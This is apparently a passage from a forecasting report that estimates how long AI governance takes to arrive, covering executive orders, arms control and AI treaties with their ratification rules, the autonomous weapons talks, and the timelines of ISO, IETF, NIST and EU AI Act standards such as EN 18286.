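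There is still a good case for fast instruments. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Wang and colleagues are much more critical, but they accept that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and pursue goals other than avoiding legal trouble. Governments can also agree on such measures internationally without reconciling their legal systems.

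The strongest argument for executive orders is that they can take effect quickly. An order that starts at once and lasts 448 days provides about 15 months of coverage before a rule that takes four years begins to apply. The rule matches that total only if it stays in force until a little more than five years after the order began. This comparison favours the order because it counts days and ignores how much each instrument requires, but early coverage is worth more when a technology improves month by month.

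Fast instruments can also turn into slower ones. The Accord's text allows that legislators may eventually write its measures into law. Something similar happened after the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, where leading companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. 496 days later, on 29 September 2025, California's governor signed SB 53, which made publishing them a legal duty for large developers. Several of the largest developers had published such frameworks by then, which probably made the duty easier to pass.

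## Negotiating a treaty and bringing it into force

The promises AI companies made in Seoul became law in California within 16 months, but no AI summit has led to a treaty so far. Governments must first agree on a treaty's text, which none of them can impose on the others, and then each must get it approved at home. Some treaties are negotiated quickly but take decades to be approved.

### From first talks to a signed text

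Trade talks are the best-measured kind of negotiation. Moser and Rose timed 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. On average, 28 months passed between governments announcing that talks would begin and announcing a deal, though this varied widely. The formal signing usually came some weeks or months later.

The number of countries mattered most. Each doubling of the number of partners cut the estimated hazard (the chance that unfinished talks reach a deal in a given period) by about 36%, so talks among 16 countries had roughly a quarter of the hazard of talks between two. The hazard halved again if the partners came from different regions of the world. If the hazard is constant over time, halving it doubles the average wait. Richer countries and those more open to trade finished sooner. Population, income differences between the partners, the amount they already traded with each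 other, and the presence of the United States or the EU made no measurable difference.

Worldwide trade rounds show a similar pattern. The first round, in 1947, had 23 countries and took six months. The Uruguay Round had 123 and took 91 months. The Doha Round, with 153, had passed 123 months without a result when Moser and Rose wrote in 2012, and it still has none. The number of countries can't be the whole explanation, because the early rounds dealt almost entirely with tariffs, while the later ones also covered services, subsidies and patents. Sources also differ on how long the rounds lasted. Moser and Rose's paper gives 22 months for the Dillon Round of the early 1960s, but their shorter summary uses a table from other economists that gives 10.

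All 88 agreements in the sample were signed, so the 28-month figure leaves out talks that collapsed. In *Lessons from Failed BITs and PTAs*, Konken and Lee (2020) counted failed talks for the United States and Canada. The United States attempted 61 bilateral investment treaties, which protect each country's investors in the other, and 19 failed. Canada attempted 63, of which 20 failed. The two countries therefore completed a little under 70% of these treaties, even though both governments in each negotiation had wanted to start. They spent 1,137 months on investment and trade negotiations that led to no agreement. If talks with many parties fail more often, as seems likely, then Moser and Rose's sample also understates how much each extra country slows negotiations.

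Bringing a deal into force can take longer than negotiating it. World Economic Forum (2016) gives Peterson Institute figures for 20 US trade deals, which on average took a year and a half to agree and more than three and a half years to reach implementation. The deal with Jordan took four months to agree and a year and a half to implement. The averages cover only successful deals.

There is less evidence on treaties about other subjects. Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, studied how long governments took to negotiate 168 agreements among several countries. When an intergovernmental organisation such as the UN made the first proposal, talks on security took longer, while talks on other subjects took less time. The organisation's involvement may not have directly caused the delay in security talks, since organisations may step in on security questions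 when governments are too divided to start by themselves. The pattern is still useful to a forecaster, who only needs to know which talks tend to be slow. Like Moser and Rose's sample, this one contains only agreements that governments concluded.

### Arms control treaties, including two that never arrived

Arms control is the most common reference class for an international agreement on advanced AI. The table below lists nine treaties that entered into force and two efforts that haven't succeeded. "Talks opened" is the date of the first meeting held to negotiate the treaty. A standing committee in Geneva negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention alongside other business, so for those two the count starts when a government first submitted a draft.

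| Treaty | Talks opened | Opened for signature | Entry into force | Years of talks | Years from signature to force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 31 Oct 1958 | 5 Aug 1963 | 10 Oct 1963 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 17 Aug 1965 | 1 Jul 1968 | 5 Mar 1970 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 10 Jul 1969 | 10 Apr 1972 | 26 Mar 1975 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
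| Chemical Weapons Convention | Mar 1980 | 13 Jan 1993 | 29 Apr 1997 | 12.8 | 4.3 |
| INF Treaty (US and Soviet medium-range missiles) | 30 Nov 1981 | 8 Dec 1987 | 1 Jun 1988 | 6.0 | 0.5 |
| Ottawa mine ban | 5 Oct 1996 | 3 Dec 1997 | 1 Mar 1999 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| New START (US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons) | May 2009 | 8 Apr 2010 | 5 Feb 2011 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Arms Trade Treaty | 2 Jul 2012 | 3 Jun 2013 | 24 Dec 2014 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
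| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 27 Mar 2017 | 20 Sep 2017 | 22 Jan 2021 | 0.5 | 3.3 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (the "Test Ban") | Jan 1994 | 24 Sep 1996 | Not in force | 2.7 | 30.2 so far |
| Fissile material cut-off treaty | UN called for talks 16 Dec 1993 | None | None | 33 so far, from the UN's call | None |

The nine treaties in force took an average of 3.6 years (median 2.8) from the opening of talks to signature, then an average of 1.8 years to enter into force. The time to signature ranged from six months to almost 13 years, so the 3.6-year average is not a reliable forecast on its own.

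Some of that spread comes from the choice of start date. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks on a test ban in 1958 and argued for years about how to check for underground explosions. In July 1963 they met in Moscow, left underground tests out of the treaty, and signed the Limited Test Ban 21 days after that meeting opened and 4.8 years after the first talks began. The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, was signed 11 months after its negotiating conference opened, but six and a half years after the UN General Assembly started the process in December 2006.

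New START was fast partly because it replaced an existing treaty, START I, which had taken nine years to negotiate. START I gave the negotiators definitions, inspection methods and a deadline of December 2009, when it expired, though they missed that deadline by four months. The EU's Digital Omnibus moved quickly for similar reasons. The INF Treaty, by contrast, had no predecessor, and the Soviet side walked out of the talks for more than a year.

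Opposing governments also couldn't block any of the three fastest multilateral treaties in the table. Canada invited governments to Ottawa in 1996 to ban landmines after a UN process that needed consensus had produced only restrictions. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013, and its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote five days later. The states with nuclear weapons stayed away from the talks on prohibiting them. In each case the supporters moved faster by going ahead without some of the countries whose behaviour they most wanted to change.

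The fissile material cut-off treaty would ban the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. The General Assembly called for it in 1993, without a vote against. In 1995 governments agreed on a mandate for negotiations in the Conference on Disarmament, a body in Geneva that decides by consensus. A committee met for a few weeks in 1998 and never resumed. The conference agreed on a programme of work in 2009, but Pakistan then blocked it, arguing that a halt to new production would lock in India's larger stocks. An average of concluded treaties leaves this effort out, although it has run for longer than any negotiation in the table. A forecaster in 1995 could have cited unanimous support, an agreed mandate and a suitable forum as reasons to expect a treaty, but 30 years later there was still none.

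### How a treaty enters into force

Where a treaty waits for a set number of ratifications, the clause may also name states that must be among them.

| Treaty | Ratifications needed | Must particular states ratify? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 3 | Yes: the US, Britain and the Soviet Union |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 43 | Yes: the same three, plus any 40 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 22 | Yes: the same three, plus any 19 |
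| Chemical Weapons Convention | 65 | No |
| Ottawa mine ban | 40 | No |
| Arms Trade Treaty | 50 | No |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 50 | No |
| Test Ban | 44 | Yes: all 44 listed by name |

The 44 states that must ratify the Test Ban before it takes effect are those that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. Several governments wanted a guarantee that the treaty wouldn't bind them while a possible nuclear rival stayed out. India objected that the list was an attempt to force it to join, and blocked the text in the Conference on Disarmament. Other governments then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote with the list still in it.

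A treaty that requires every country on a list to ratify can be unlikely to enter into force even when each country is likely to ratify. If each of the 44 countries on the Test Ban's list had a 98% chance of eventually ratifying, and their decisions were independent, the chance that all 44 would ratify would be 0.98^44, or 41%. At 95% each, it would be about 10%. Under the same assumption of independence, a treaty that needs any 50 of some 190 countries is practically certain to enter into force, even if each has only an even chance of ratifying. Real decisions are not independent, since governments watch one another, but the Test Ban's chances are still poor. Its list contains India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and North Korea, and none of these was anywhere near 95%.

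Ratifications are still needed from nine of the 44 required countries. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed without ratifying, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have never signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023. Nearly 180 countries have ratified the treaty, and more than 80 had done so by the end of 2001. If it had required ratification by any 65 countries, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did, it would have been in force by about then.

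Including the pending treaty changes the answer here too. The nine treaties in force took a combined 6,046 days from signature to entry into force, and the Test Ban had been pending for 11,029 days by early December 2026. Counted as in the ten-proposal example, that is nine successes in 17,075 days, or one per 5.2 years of waiting, compared with an average of 1.8 years for the successes alone. However, a constant hazard fits badly because a single treaty accounts for most of the waiting time. A survival curve is more informative. Six of the ten treaties were in force within two years of signature and nine within five, while the Test Ban may never enter into force.

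An entry-into-force clause that names no states can even push reluctant governments to join. The Chemical Weapons Convention received its 65th ratification in October 1996, which fixed its entry into force for 29 April 1997 whatever the US Senate did. The convention restricts trade in some chemicals with countries outside it, and only members could take part in running its inspection body. The Senate approved it on 24 April, five days before it took effect. Under the Test Ban's rule, a named state that holds out loses little, because the treaty doesn't start without it.

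If a treaty can enter into force without particular countries, it may start without the ones it was written for. No state with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty that prohibits them, and the United States, Russia and China are all outside the mine ban. A forecast of whether an AI treaty will be in force by some date can therefore be very different from a forecast of whether it will bind the countries where the leading AI companies are based.

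### Why governments sign and don't ratify

The ratification gap is the share of a treaty's signatories that haven't ratified it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked for its causes in a database of 128 arms control agreements at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. In their data the gap was 28% for the nuclear prohibition treaty, 27% for the Outer Space Treaty and 25% (33 states) for the Arms Trade Treaty. They note that current UN records show smaller gaps for two of these treaties, with 25 signatories yet to ratify the Arms Trade Treaty and 21 yet to ratify the nuclear prohibition treaty.

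They tested whether the gap is predicted by the number of ways an agreement provides to verify compliance, whether it has procedures for compliance and disputes, and whether it has two parties or many. None had a statistically significant relationship with the gap, though agreements with more verification had, if anything, slightly smaller gaps. This is evidence against the common worry that strict inspection deters governments, but it is weaker than it sounds.

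The gap doesn't account for how long ago each state signed, so a government that signed last year counts the same as one that signed in 1967. The largest gap in the database, 100%, is for the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which its negotiators designed as a political agreement so that it would not need the Senate's approval. The analysis also leaves out the entry-into-force clause, the design choice that has held up the Test Ban. Governments know roughly what their legislatures will accept, so they may refuse to sign a strict treaty that they couldn't ratify. Their absence from the data would hide any effect of strictness on ratification.

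Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that domestic politics probably explains the gap, based on other research and on individual cases, most of them American. They did not test this on their database. The American cases appear to support the explanation. Treaties need a two-thirds majority in the Senate, which rejected the Test Ban by 51 votes to 48 in October 1999. In 2019 President Trump withdrew the US signature from the Arms Trade Treaty, which the Obama administration had signed in 2013.

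Party control of the Senate predicts little about what happened to five arms control treaties, though the two-thirds rule gives any opposition more power. If partisan opposition were the main obstacle, treaties should do worst when the president's opponents hold the majority. Opponents held it for the INF Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Test Ban, and only the Test Ban failed. The president's party held it for New START, which passed, and for SALT II, a 1979 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. SALT II never got a vote because President Carter asked the Senate to put it aside after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

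Among the nine states missing from the Test Ban, domestic opposition describes the United States well, but India, Pakistan and North Korea poorly. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons within weeks of each other in 1998, and Russia said that it was revoking its ratification to match the American position. Most of these governments seem to be responding to a rival, and their own legislatures wouldn't stop them if they changed their minds. Andersson Sundén and colleagues themselves say that China's delays owe more to strategic calculation and bargaining between ministries than to its legislature.

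Trade agreements allow a more direct test. *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation*, a statistical study of how political systems affect trade talks, found that negotiations take longer when governments face more political constraints at home. This supports the domestic explanation, but only for the time before signature. The study also found that deeper agreements, which reach further into each country's own rules, take significantly longer to negotiate and to ratify, so the content of a trade agreement matters too.

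The difference is probably because most arms control agreements regulate armies, while deep trade agreements change the rules for private companies, which can lobby. An agreement on AI safety would be closer to a trade agreement, since private companies build the most advanced systems. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also warn that companies, unlike armies, can move to countries with looser rules. They cite Meta's decision to withhold a model from the EU as a hint that this has begun, but treat it as an open question. For AI, I'd therefore put less weight on the arms control result about design and more on the trade result.

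American presidents can also avoid the two-thirds rule. Most US international agreements are executive agreements, not treaties in the constitutional sense, and Congress usually approves trade deals by simple majorities. The Iran deal had no approving vote, which made it quick to start and easy to leave. Trump withdrew from it in May 2018, less than three years after it was agreed. A forecasting question about a US–China "treaty" on AI could therefore resolve no even if the two governments had reached an agreement and were complying with it.

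### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, produced the first binding international treaty on AI. A preparatory committee began work in 2019, and a drafting committee took over in 2022. Foreign ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024, as Agence Europe's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on regulating AI* reported, and it opened for signature on 5 September. Adoption therefore came about five years after the preparatory committee began work and about two years after the drafting committee took over.

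The drafters kept the duties light. Under Article 3 (Council of the EU, 2024), each party must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting for them. It must also address the risks from other companies, but it can choose how, as long as it declares its choice.

Even so, ratification has been slow. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories as of 23 October 2026, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. Ten had signed on the first day. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026, 617 days after it signed (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament had given its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU also declared that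 it would meet its duties concerning companies through the AI Act, so ratifying added little to what it was already doing.

The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. The only ratification so far is the EU's, and the EU isn't a member, so at least three of the remaining four have to come from member states. No EU country has signed in its own name, so in practice those three have to come from the 19 members outside the EU, 15 of which have signed. If the fifth ratification came in December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

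That looks unlikely. By 23 October, the time since each of the 21 signatories had signed added up to about 34 years, with one ratification. At that rate, the remaining 20 would produce one ratification every 21 months, and four more would take about seven years. A rate based on one event is very uncertain, and this one is probably too low, because governments need time to prepare legislation and several signed only in 2026. But preparation can be slow. Switzerland's government decided in February 2025 to ratify, and planned to have a draft of the necessary legal changes ready for consultation only by the end of 2026.

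The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Ottawa mine ban and the Arms Trade Treaty each needed at least 40 ratifications, and all three were in force within two years of opening for signature. The AI convention had still not entered into force after two years despite its low ratification threshold, presumably because few governments see any urgency in ratifying a text that requires so little of them.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

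Governments have been discussing weapons that select and attack targets with little or no human control for longer than any other AI topic. They do so under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus.

In November 2013 the parties agreed to hold informal meetings of experts, which took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. At the end of 2016 they replaced these with a formal group of governmental experts. In 2021 they failed to agree on negotiating a treaty. In 2023 they renewed the group's work and asked it to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" by the end of 2026. Their decision, reproduced in a UN (2025) meeting report, left open whether the instrument would be binding. Also in 2023, the UN Secretary-General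 called for a binding treaty by 2026.

Support grew quickly near the end of this mandate. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from the group's draft text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. That autumn, 156 states backed a UN resolution on the subject. By August 2026, more than 70 states were ready to negotiate, including 66 parties to the convention (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). The expert group's chair told a UN preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September.

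The review conference to decide the next step met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 and ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November. Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules on a short timetable, and that Russia, the United States and Israel were among those opposed. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. The parties pledged further talks to develop new rules within two years, but again left open whether the rules would be binding. The Swiss chair called this a significant achievement, while a diplomat from a country that wanted a treaty called it "disappointing but could have been much worse".

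News reports of the outcome differ in a way that matters for forecasts. Farge reports that the parties aim to develop rules within two years. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that they agreed to start drafting an instrument over the next two years. A draft still under discussion in November 2028 would fit the second account but miss the aim described in the first. Neither account guarantees a treaty.

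By November 2026, these talks had run for 13 years since the first mandate and about two since the first draft text, which is the closest thing to a proposal. The longer count is better suited to estimating whether this forum will ever produce a treaty. After 13 years without one, the formula for events that have never happened gives a chance of about 13% in the next two years. The deadline and the existing draft are reasons for a higher estimate, but any one of the 128 parties can block a text, and three major military powers have already indicated that they oppose binding rules. A chance below 13% seems right for a binding treaty by the end of 2028, and one well above 13% for a non-binding text.

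Growing support does little to change this while the consensus rule applies, because additional supporters give the group no more power over Russia. But the same convention's parties did adopt a ban on lasers designed to blind people in October 1995, less than two years after their experts had started work on it, and the ban entered into force in July 1998. No army depended on blinding lasers then, whereas Farge notes that armies are already using weapons with some autonomy in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East.

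Growing support for a treaty on autonomous weapons would matter much more if the supporters negotiated outside the convention, and some observers and former military officials told Farge that states should be ready to consider this. The ban on cluster bombs, which scatter smaller explosives over a wide area, is a close precedent. In November 2006 the convention's parties refused to negotiate a ban, and in February 2007 Norway hosted the first meeting of a separate process. Governments signed a treaty 21 months after that meeting, and it entered into force 20 months later, in August 2010. If supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty waited for the new mandate to expire and then moved at the same speed from early 2029, they would sign in late 2030 and the treaty would enter into force around the middle of 2032. The United States, Russia and Israel would probably not join, as none of them has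 joined the ban on cluster bombs.

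## Technical standards

Standards bodies take about as long as treaty negotiators, even though governments don't have to ratify what they publish and most of these bodies don't let one country block a text. The arms control treaties that entered into force took a median of 2.8 years to negotiate, while the best-measured groups of technical standards took between three and four years on average. If a law relies on a standard that nobody has written yet, the time needed to write it can delay the law too, as it did with the AI Act's high-risk duties.

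### The stages of an ISO standard

ISO shares its procedures with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical technology. Their current directives, ISO/IEC (2026), came into force on 5 October 2026 and set how long each formal step lasts.

| Stage | Document | Vote or consultation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposal | New work item proposal | 12 weeks, or 8 if the committee's chair decides so |
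| Preparatory | Working draft | None; experts write until they agree |
| Committee | Committee draft | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft; the chair can omit this stage |
| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | 12 weeks, and 8 for a repeat vote |
| Approval | Final draft | 6 weeks; not needed if the enquiry led to no technical changes |
| Publication | International Standard | Up to 6 weeks to publish |

A proposal now needs two thirds of the votes, although ISO's shorter public summary lists a simple majority. The final vote now lasts six weeks instead of two months. In the committee stage, the chair decides when members have reached consensus, which the directives define as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Opponents have a right to be heard but no veto.

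A project that goes through every stage once spends at least 34 weeks in votes and consultations. The quickest route skips the committee stage and the final vote and takes 20 weeks. Clerical work can take longer than the votes and consultations. Committee staff have up to 16 weeks to hand over the enquiry draft and another 16 to prepare the final text, and head office has 12 weeks to send that text out for the final vote.

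Until October 2026, committees chose a track of 18, 24 or 36 months when they started a project. ISO's planning chart measures these tracks from members' approval of the proposal to publication. The 24-month track gives experts about one year to produce an enquiry draft, and the 36-month track gives them about two. Both then allow the same 12 months for translation, voting, answering comments and publication. On the chart, the final vote adds only about four weeks.

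ISO (2026) replaced the tracks with a single limit. A project must reach the approval stage within 36 months of entering the work programme, and the enquiry stage six months before that, or ISO cancels it automatically. A committee can ask for one extension of up to 12 months. ISO calls the new limit stricter, but it ends before the final vote, whereas the old 36-month limit ran until publication.

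The limit also doesn't cover the whole process. A topic can spend 24 months as a "preliminary work item" before anyone formally proposes a standard. Those months, the proposal ballot, an extended project and the final steps could together take more than six years without breaking any rules.

### How cancelled projects shorten the average

ISO standards published in 2002 had taken 3.6 years on average, according to *TMB Communiqué No. 19*, a newsletter from the board that oversees ISO's technical work. The newsletter presented this as an improvement and gave two reasons. Projects had started from more mature documents, and committees had re-registered, at a later stage, some projects that ISO had cancelled for exceeding the time limit.

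The recorded average time to develop a standard can fall without a standard reaching anyone sooner. If experts arrive with a mature document, they have already done much of the writing before the recorded period begins. Re-registering a project restarts the count and removes its earlier years from the record.

Suppose a committee publishes ten standards. Seven take three years each, and three take six years each, so the true average is 3.9 years. If ISO cancels the three slow ones after five years and the committee re-registers them at the enquiry stage, the record shows one year for each. The recorded average falls to 2.4 years. (The numbers are invented, and ISO didn't publish how many projects had restarted in this way.)

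The same problem arises when a sponsor reintroduces an expired bill in Congress, and the solution is again to count from the first version. The average excludes projects that ISO cancelled for good. Cancellation is a competing risk, and a stricter time limit could make published standards look faster simply by removing more of the slow projects.

ISO has both shortened and lengthened its time limits. In September 2003 it cut the maximum from seven years to five and introduced tracks of two, three and four years. The default then was three years, which is close to today's limit, so ISO's idea of a reasonable time has changed little since. ISO has generally told newcomers to expect about three years from first proposal to publication, but that is a rule of thumb, unlike the measured 3.6 years.

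In ISO27001security's *Updated ISO/IEC Directives*, a long-serving member of ISO and IEC's information security committee expects the new limit to make some standards less polished, because committees will run out of time to settle comments. The same writer warns that national bodies could kill a standard they dislike by dragging out arguments until the deadline passes. That is one member's self-described cynical opinion, but automatic cancellation does give opponents a reason to stall. The incentive isn't new, since ISO also cancelled late projects under its older limits.

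### Internet and cryptography standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the standards that run the internet and publishes them as documents called RFCs. Huitema's *Evaluation of a Sample of RFCs Produced in 2018* traced a random sample back to the first individual drafts. The average document took three years and four months from that draft to publication: two years and ten months in a working group, three to four months in final review, and three to four months in editing and production.

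This was one engineer's study, not an official IETF measurement. It leaves out drafts that never became RFCs, and some RFCs aren't standards. But it starts from an individual's first draft, which is a better starting point than ISO's because it comes before any committee has agreed to work on the subject. The working group took 85% of the time, so without the IETF's final review the average document would have arrived only about 10% sooner.

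The IETF used to set standards faster, but it slowed down between 1993 and 2003, as the internet became commercial. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2012) examines why. In its model, all committee members gain from having a common standard, but each prefers one that suits their own technology. They hold out for a version that suits them better, and the delay grows with the amount at stake.

Simcoe tested whether commercial conflict delays standards by comparing documents that needed the IETF's endorsement as standards with documents the IETF published only for information. Companies have little reason to fight over the informational documents. As commercial participation grew, the standards slowed down relative to the informational documents. General growth or heavier paperwork should have slowed both kinds about equally, so the difference suggests that conflict over who would benefit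 caused much of the delay.

The US standards agency NIST took much longer to produce a set of encryption standards, even though it didn't need a committee of rivals to agree. A large enough quantum computer could break the encryption that protects most internet traffic, so NIST called for replacements on 20 December 2016. Researchers around the world submitted candidates and spent years trying to break one another's. NIST chose four algorithms in July 2022, published draft standards for three of them on 24 August 2023, and issued the final versions on 13 August 2024.

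NIST's post-quantum cryptography standards took 7.7 years from the call for submissions to publication, but only 355 days from the first drafts. Measured from the first formal text, the usual definition of a proposal, they look among the fastest standards anywhere. Researchers spent most of the earlier years trying to break the candidate schemes. In early 2022 one of them broke Rainbow, a signature scheme that had reached the final round, with a weekend's computing on a laptop. If the process had ended two years earlier, Rainbow might have become a federal standard.

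### The standards for the AI Act

CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, write most European standards. In June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, they set up a joint committee on AI called JTC 21. On 22 May 2023 the Commission asked them for standards in ten areas to support the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation for member states' officials, gives the original deadline as April 2025.

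The committee missed its original deadline. CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays in September 2024, and the Commission replaced the request on 23 June 2025. The new request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (European Commission, 2025), set a deadline of 31 August 2025, only 69 days later. That date was unrealistic, because the first mature drafts weren't due for public consultation until the end of the year. A presentation to the Council three months after the decision gave the new deadline as August 2026.

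The Commission had sent its first request for standards more than a year before the AI Act became law, while the Council and the Parliament were still amending the proposal. This gave the experts more time, but the Commission then had to rewrite the request to match the final text. The subject was also new, and Smith, who chairs an AI quality consortium, points out that the Commission wanted standards in areas with no established practice to write down.

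The committee's size slowed its work further. Smith reports in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* that JTC 21 drew hundreds of experts from 35 countries, more than anyone in European standards work had seen. According to the Council of the EU presentation, many of them had never drafted a standard. Simcoe's model would predict this wide interest, since the standards will affect the compliance costs of every company that sells a high-risk AI system in Europe.

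It was also normal for standards supporting EU law to arrive late. Smith lists several cases, including a revision of the cement standard that had dragged on for more than a decade, and cybersecurity standards for radio equipment that became available to manufacturers only in 2025. These are all examples of late standards, so they don't show how often standards are late. They should still have made a forecaster in 2023 doubt that a first-of-its-kind set of ten standards would arrive in 23 months.

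### Skipping the final vote

CEN and CENELEC normally ask national members to vote on a standard twice, first at the enquiry and then on the final text (the formal vote). In mid-October 2025, their technical boards agreed that a draft approved at the enquiry could go straight to publication, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. The aim was to have the AI standards ready by the end of 2026. The boards also asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish the six most delayed drafts.

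The objection to the October decision is that it weakens consensus, which is the main reason to trust a standard written by private bodies. The working groups receive the six drafts for information and final comments after the small group has finished them. Smith describes heated debates among the experts about working methods and participation rules. Skipping the vote causes a second problem, because members who object at the enquiry can usually check whether the committee has fixed the text and vote against it if it hasn't. Under the October decision, their comments wait for the next edition.

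That would matter less for a voluntary standard. But once the Official Journal lists a harmonised standard, authorities must prove that a company following it is breaking the law. A flaw that members had pointed out could therefore protect a company until the next edition replaced the first.

CEN-CENELEC replied that the enquiry is still open to all national members and stakeholders, that the working groups see each draft beforehand, and that JTC 21 will start on the next edition immediately after publication. It called the measures exceptional and temporary. Even before October 2025, CEN's ordinary rules let a committee skip the formal vote, unless the consultant who checks the draft against the law had given a negative assessment that the committee hadn't resolved.

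The reply is convincing about the vote but less so about the drafting group, because a public enquiry is a poor substitute for helping to write the text. Direct publication after a successful enquiry was described as temporary, but according to CEN-CENELEC's *Improving the EN Development Process*, it becomes the default for all European standards in early 2027. The permanent rule does address the strongest objection, since the new text must go to a formal vote if a committee agrees on technical changes after the enquiry.

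The dispute over openness continues. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to be more transparent about how EU standards for AI are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### The first standard to arrive

EN 18286 sets out the quality management system that providers of high-risk AI must have, meaning the procedures and records they use to keep their systems within the law. CEN submitted the draft to the enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to the iTeh Standards catalogue entry *prEN 18286*. Digital Policy Alert dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and the publication of its reference in the Official Journal, which gave it legal effect, to 14 October 2026.

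| Step | Days |
| --- | --- |
| Commission's request to start of enquiry | 892 |
| Start of enquiry to adoption | 255 |
| Adoption to reference in the Official Journal | 94 |
| Total | 1,241 |

The adoption date is a little uncertain. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* says that the two bodies approved the standard in June, and a later catalogue entry records that an approval vote closed on 11 June. The code in that entry could mean either that members held the formal vote or that they skipped it. Using the June date would move 31 days from the second row to the third.

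Either way, 72% of the time had passed before the enquiry opened. CEN and CENELEC are cutting the formal vote to four weeks, so skipping the vote saves about 2% of a process this long, plus some preparation time. If the aim was speed, the drafting group was the more useful of the two October measures, but it was also the more contentious.

EN 18286 was adopted 21 days before the high-risk duties were originally due to start, but gained legal effect 73 days after that date. So even the fastest standard would have been too late if the EU hadn't postponed the duties.

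All the measured durations cover only standards that reached publication:

| Standards | Clock starts | Clock stops | Years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO standards published in 2002 | Project registration, with restarted projects counted from their return | Publication | 3.6 (average) |
| Sample of 2018 RFCs | First individual draft | Publication | 3.3 (average) |
| NIST's first three post-quantum standards | Call for candidates | Publication | 7.7 |
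| The same three | First draft standards | Publication | 1.0 |
| EN 18286 | Commission's request | Reference in the Official Journal | 3.4 |

### Voluntary standards and standards with legal force

EN 18286 doesn't look slow in that table, but a similar international standard came out 31 months earlier. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, which describes a management system for organisations that develop or use AI, in December 2023, seven months after the Commission's request.

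The European Commission didn't adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as it was, because the standard's goals and definitions don't match the AI Act's. ISO/IEC 42001 helps organisations manage AI according to objectives they largely set themselves. Under EN 18286, quality means complying with the Act's requirements for providers, including those that protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The 2025 request allows CEN and CENELEC to build on international standards only where they are compatible with the Act.

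A standard with legal force will probably take longer, for several reasons. The committee can't choose an easier subject or drop a disputed part, because the law fixes what the standard must cover. ISO committees that can't agree may publish a weaker document called a technical specification, but that would not satisfy a company that needs a presumption of compliance. The text must also show which clause meets which article of the law, and the Commission then reviews it. For EN 18286, the review and the listing took about three months after adoption. The higher stakes also attract more participants, and Simcoe's findings suggest that they will argue for longer.

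A law can also speed up its standards. It sets a deadline, and the Commission gives CEN and CENELEC grants for the work and sends officials to the committee's meetings. There is little evidence on the net effect. One finished standard took 3.4 years, about the average for a voluntary standard, but it covers only one of the ten requested areas.

Those nine are still missing:

- risk management
- the governance and quality of datasets
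- record keeping through logs
- transparency and information for users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- conformity assessment, meaning how to check that a system complies

The remaining nine areas had been pending for 3.5 years by early December 2026, so the average wait for all ten must exceed 3.5 years. If standards for all nine arrived on 2 December 2027, when the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin, the average would be 4.4 years. One document may cover several areas, so there may be fewer than nine more standards.

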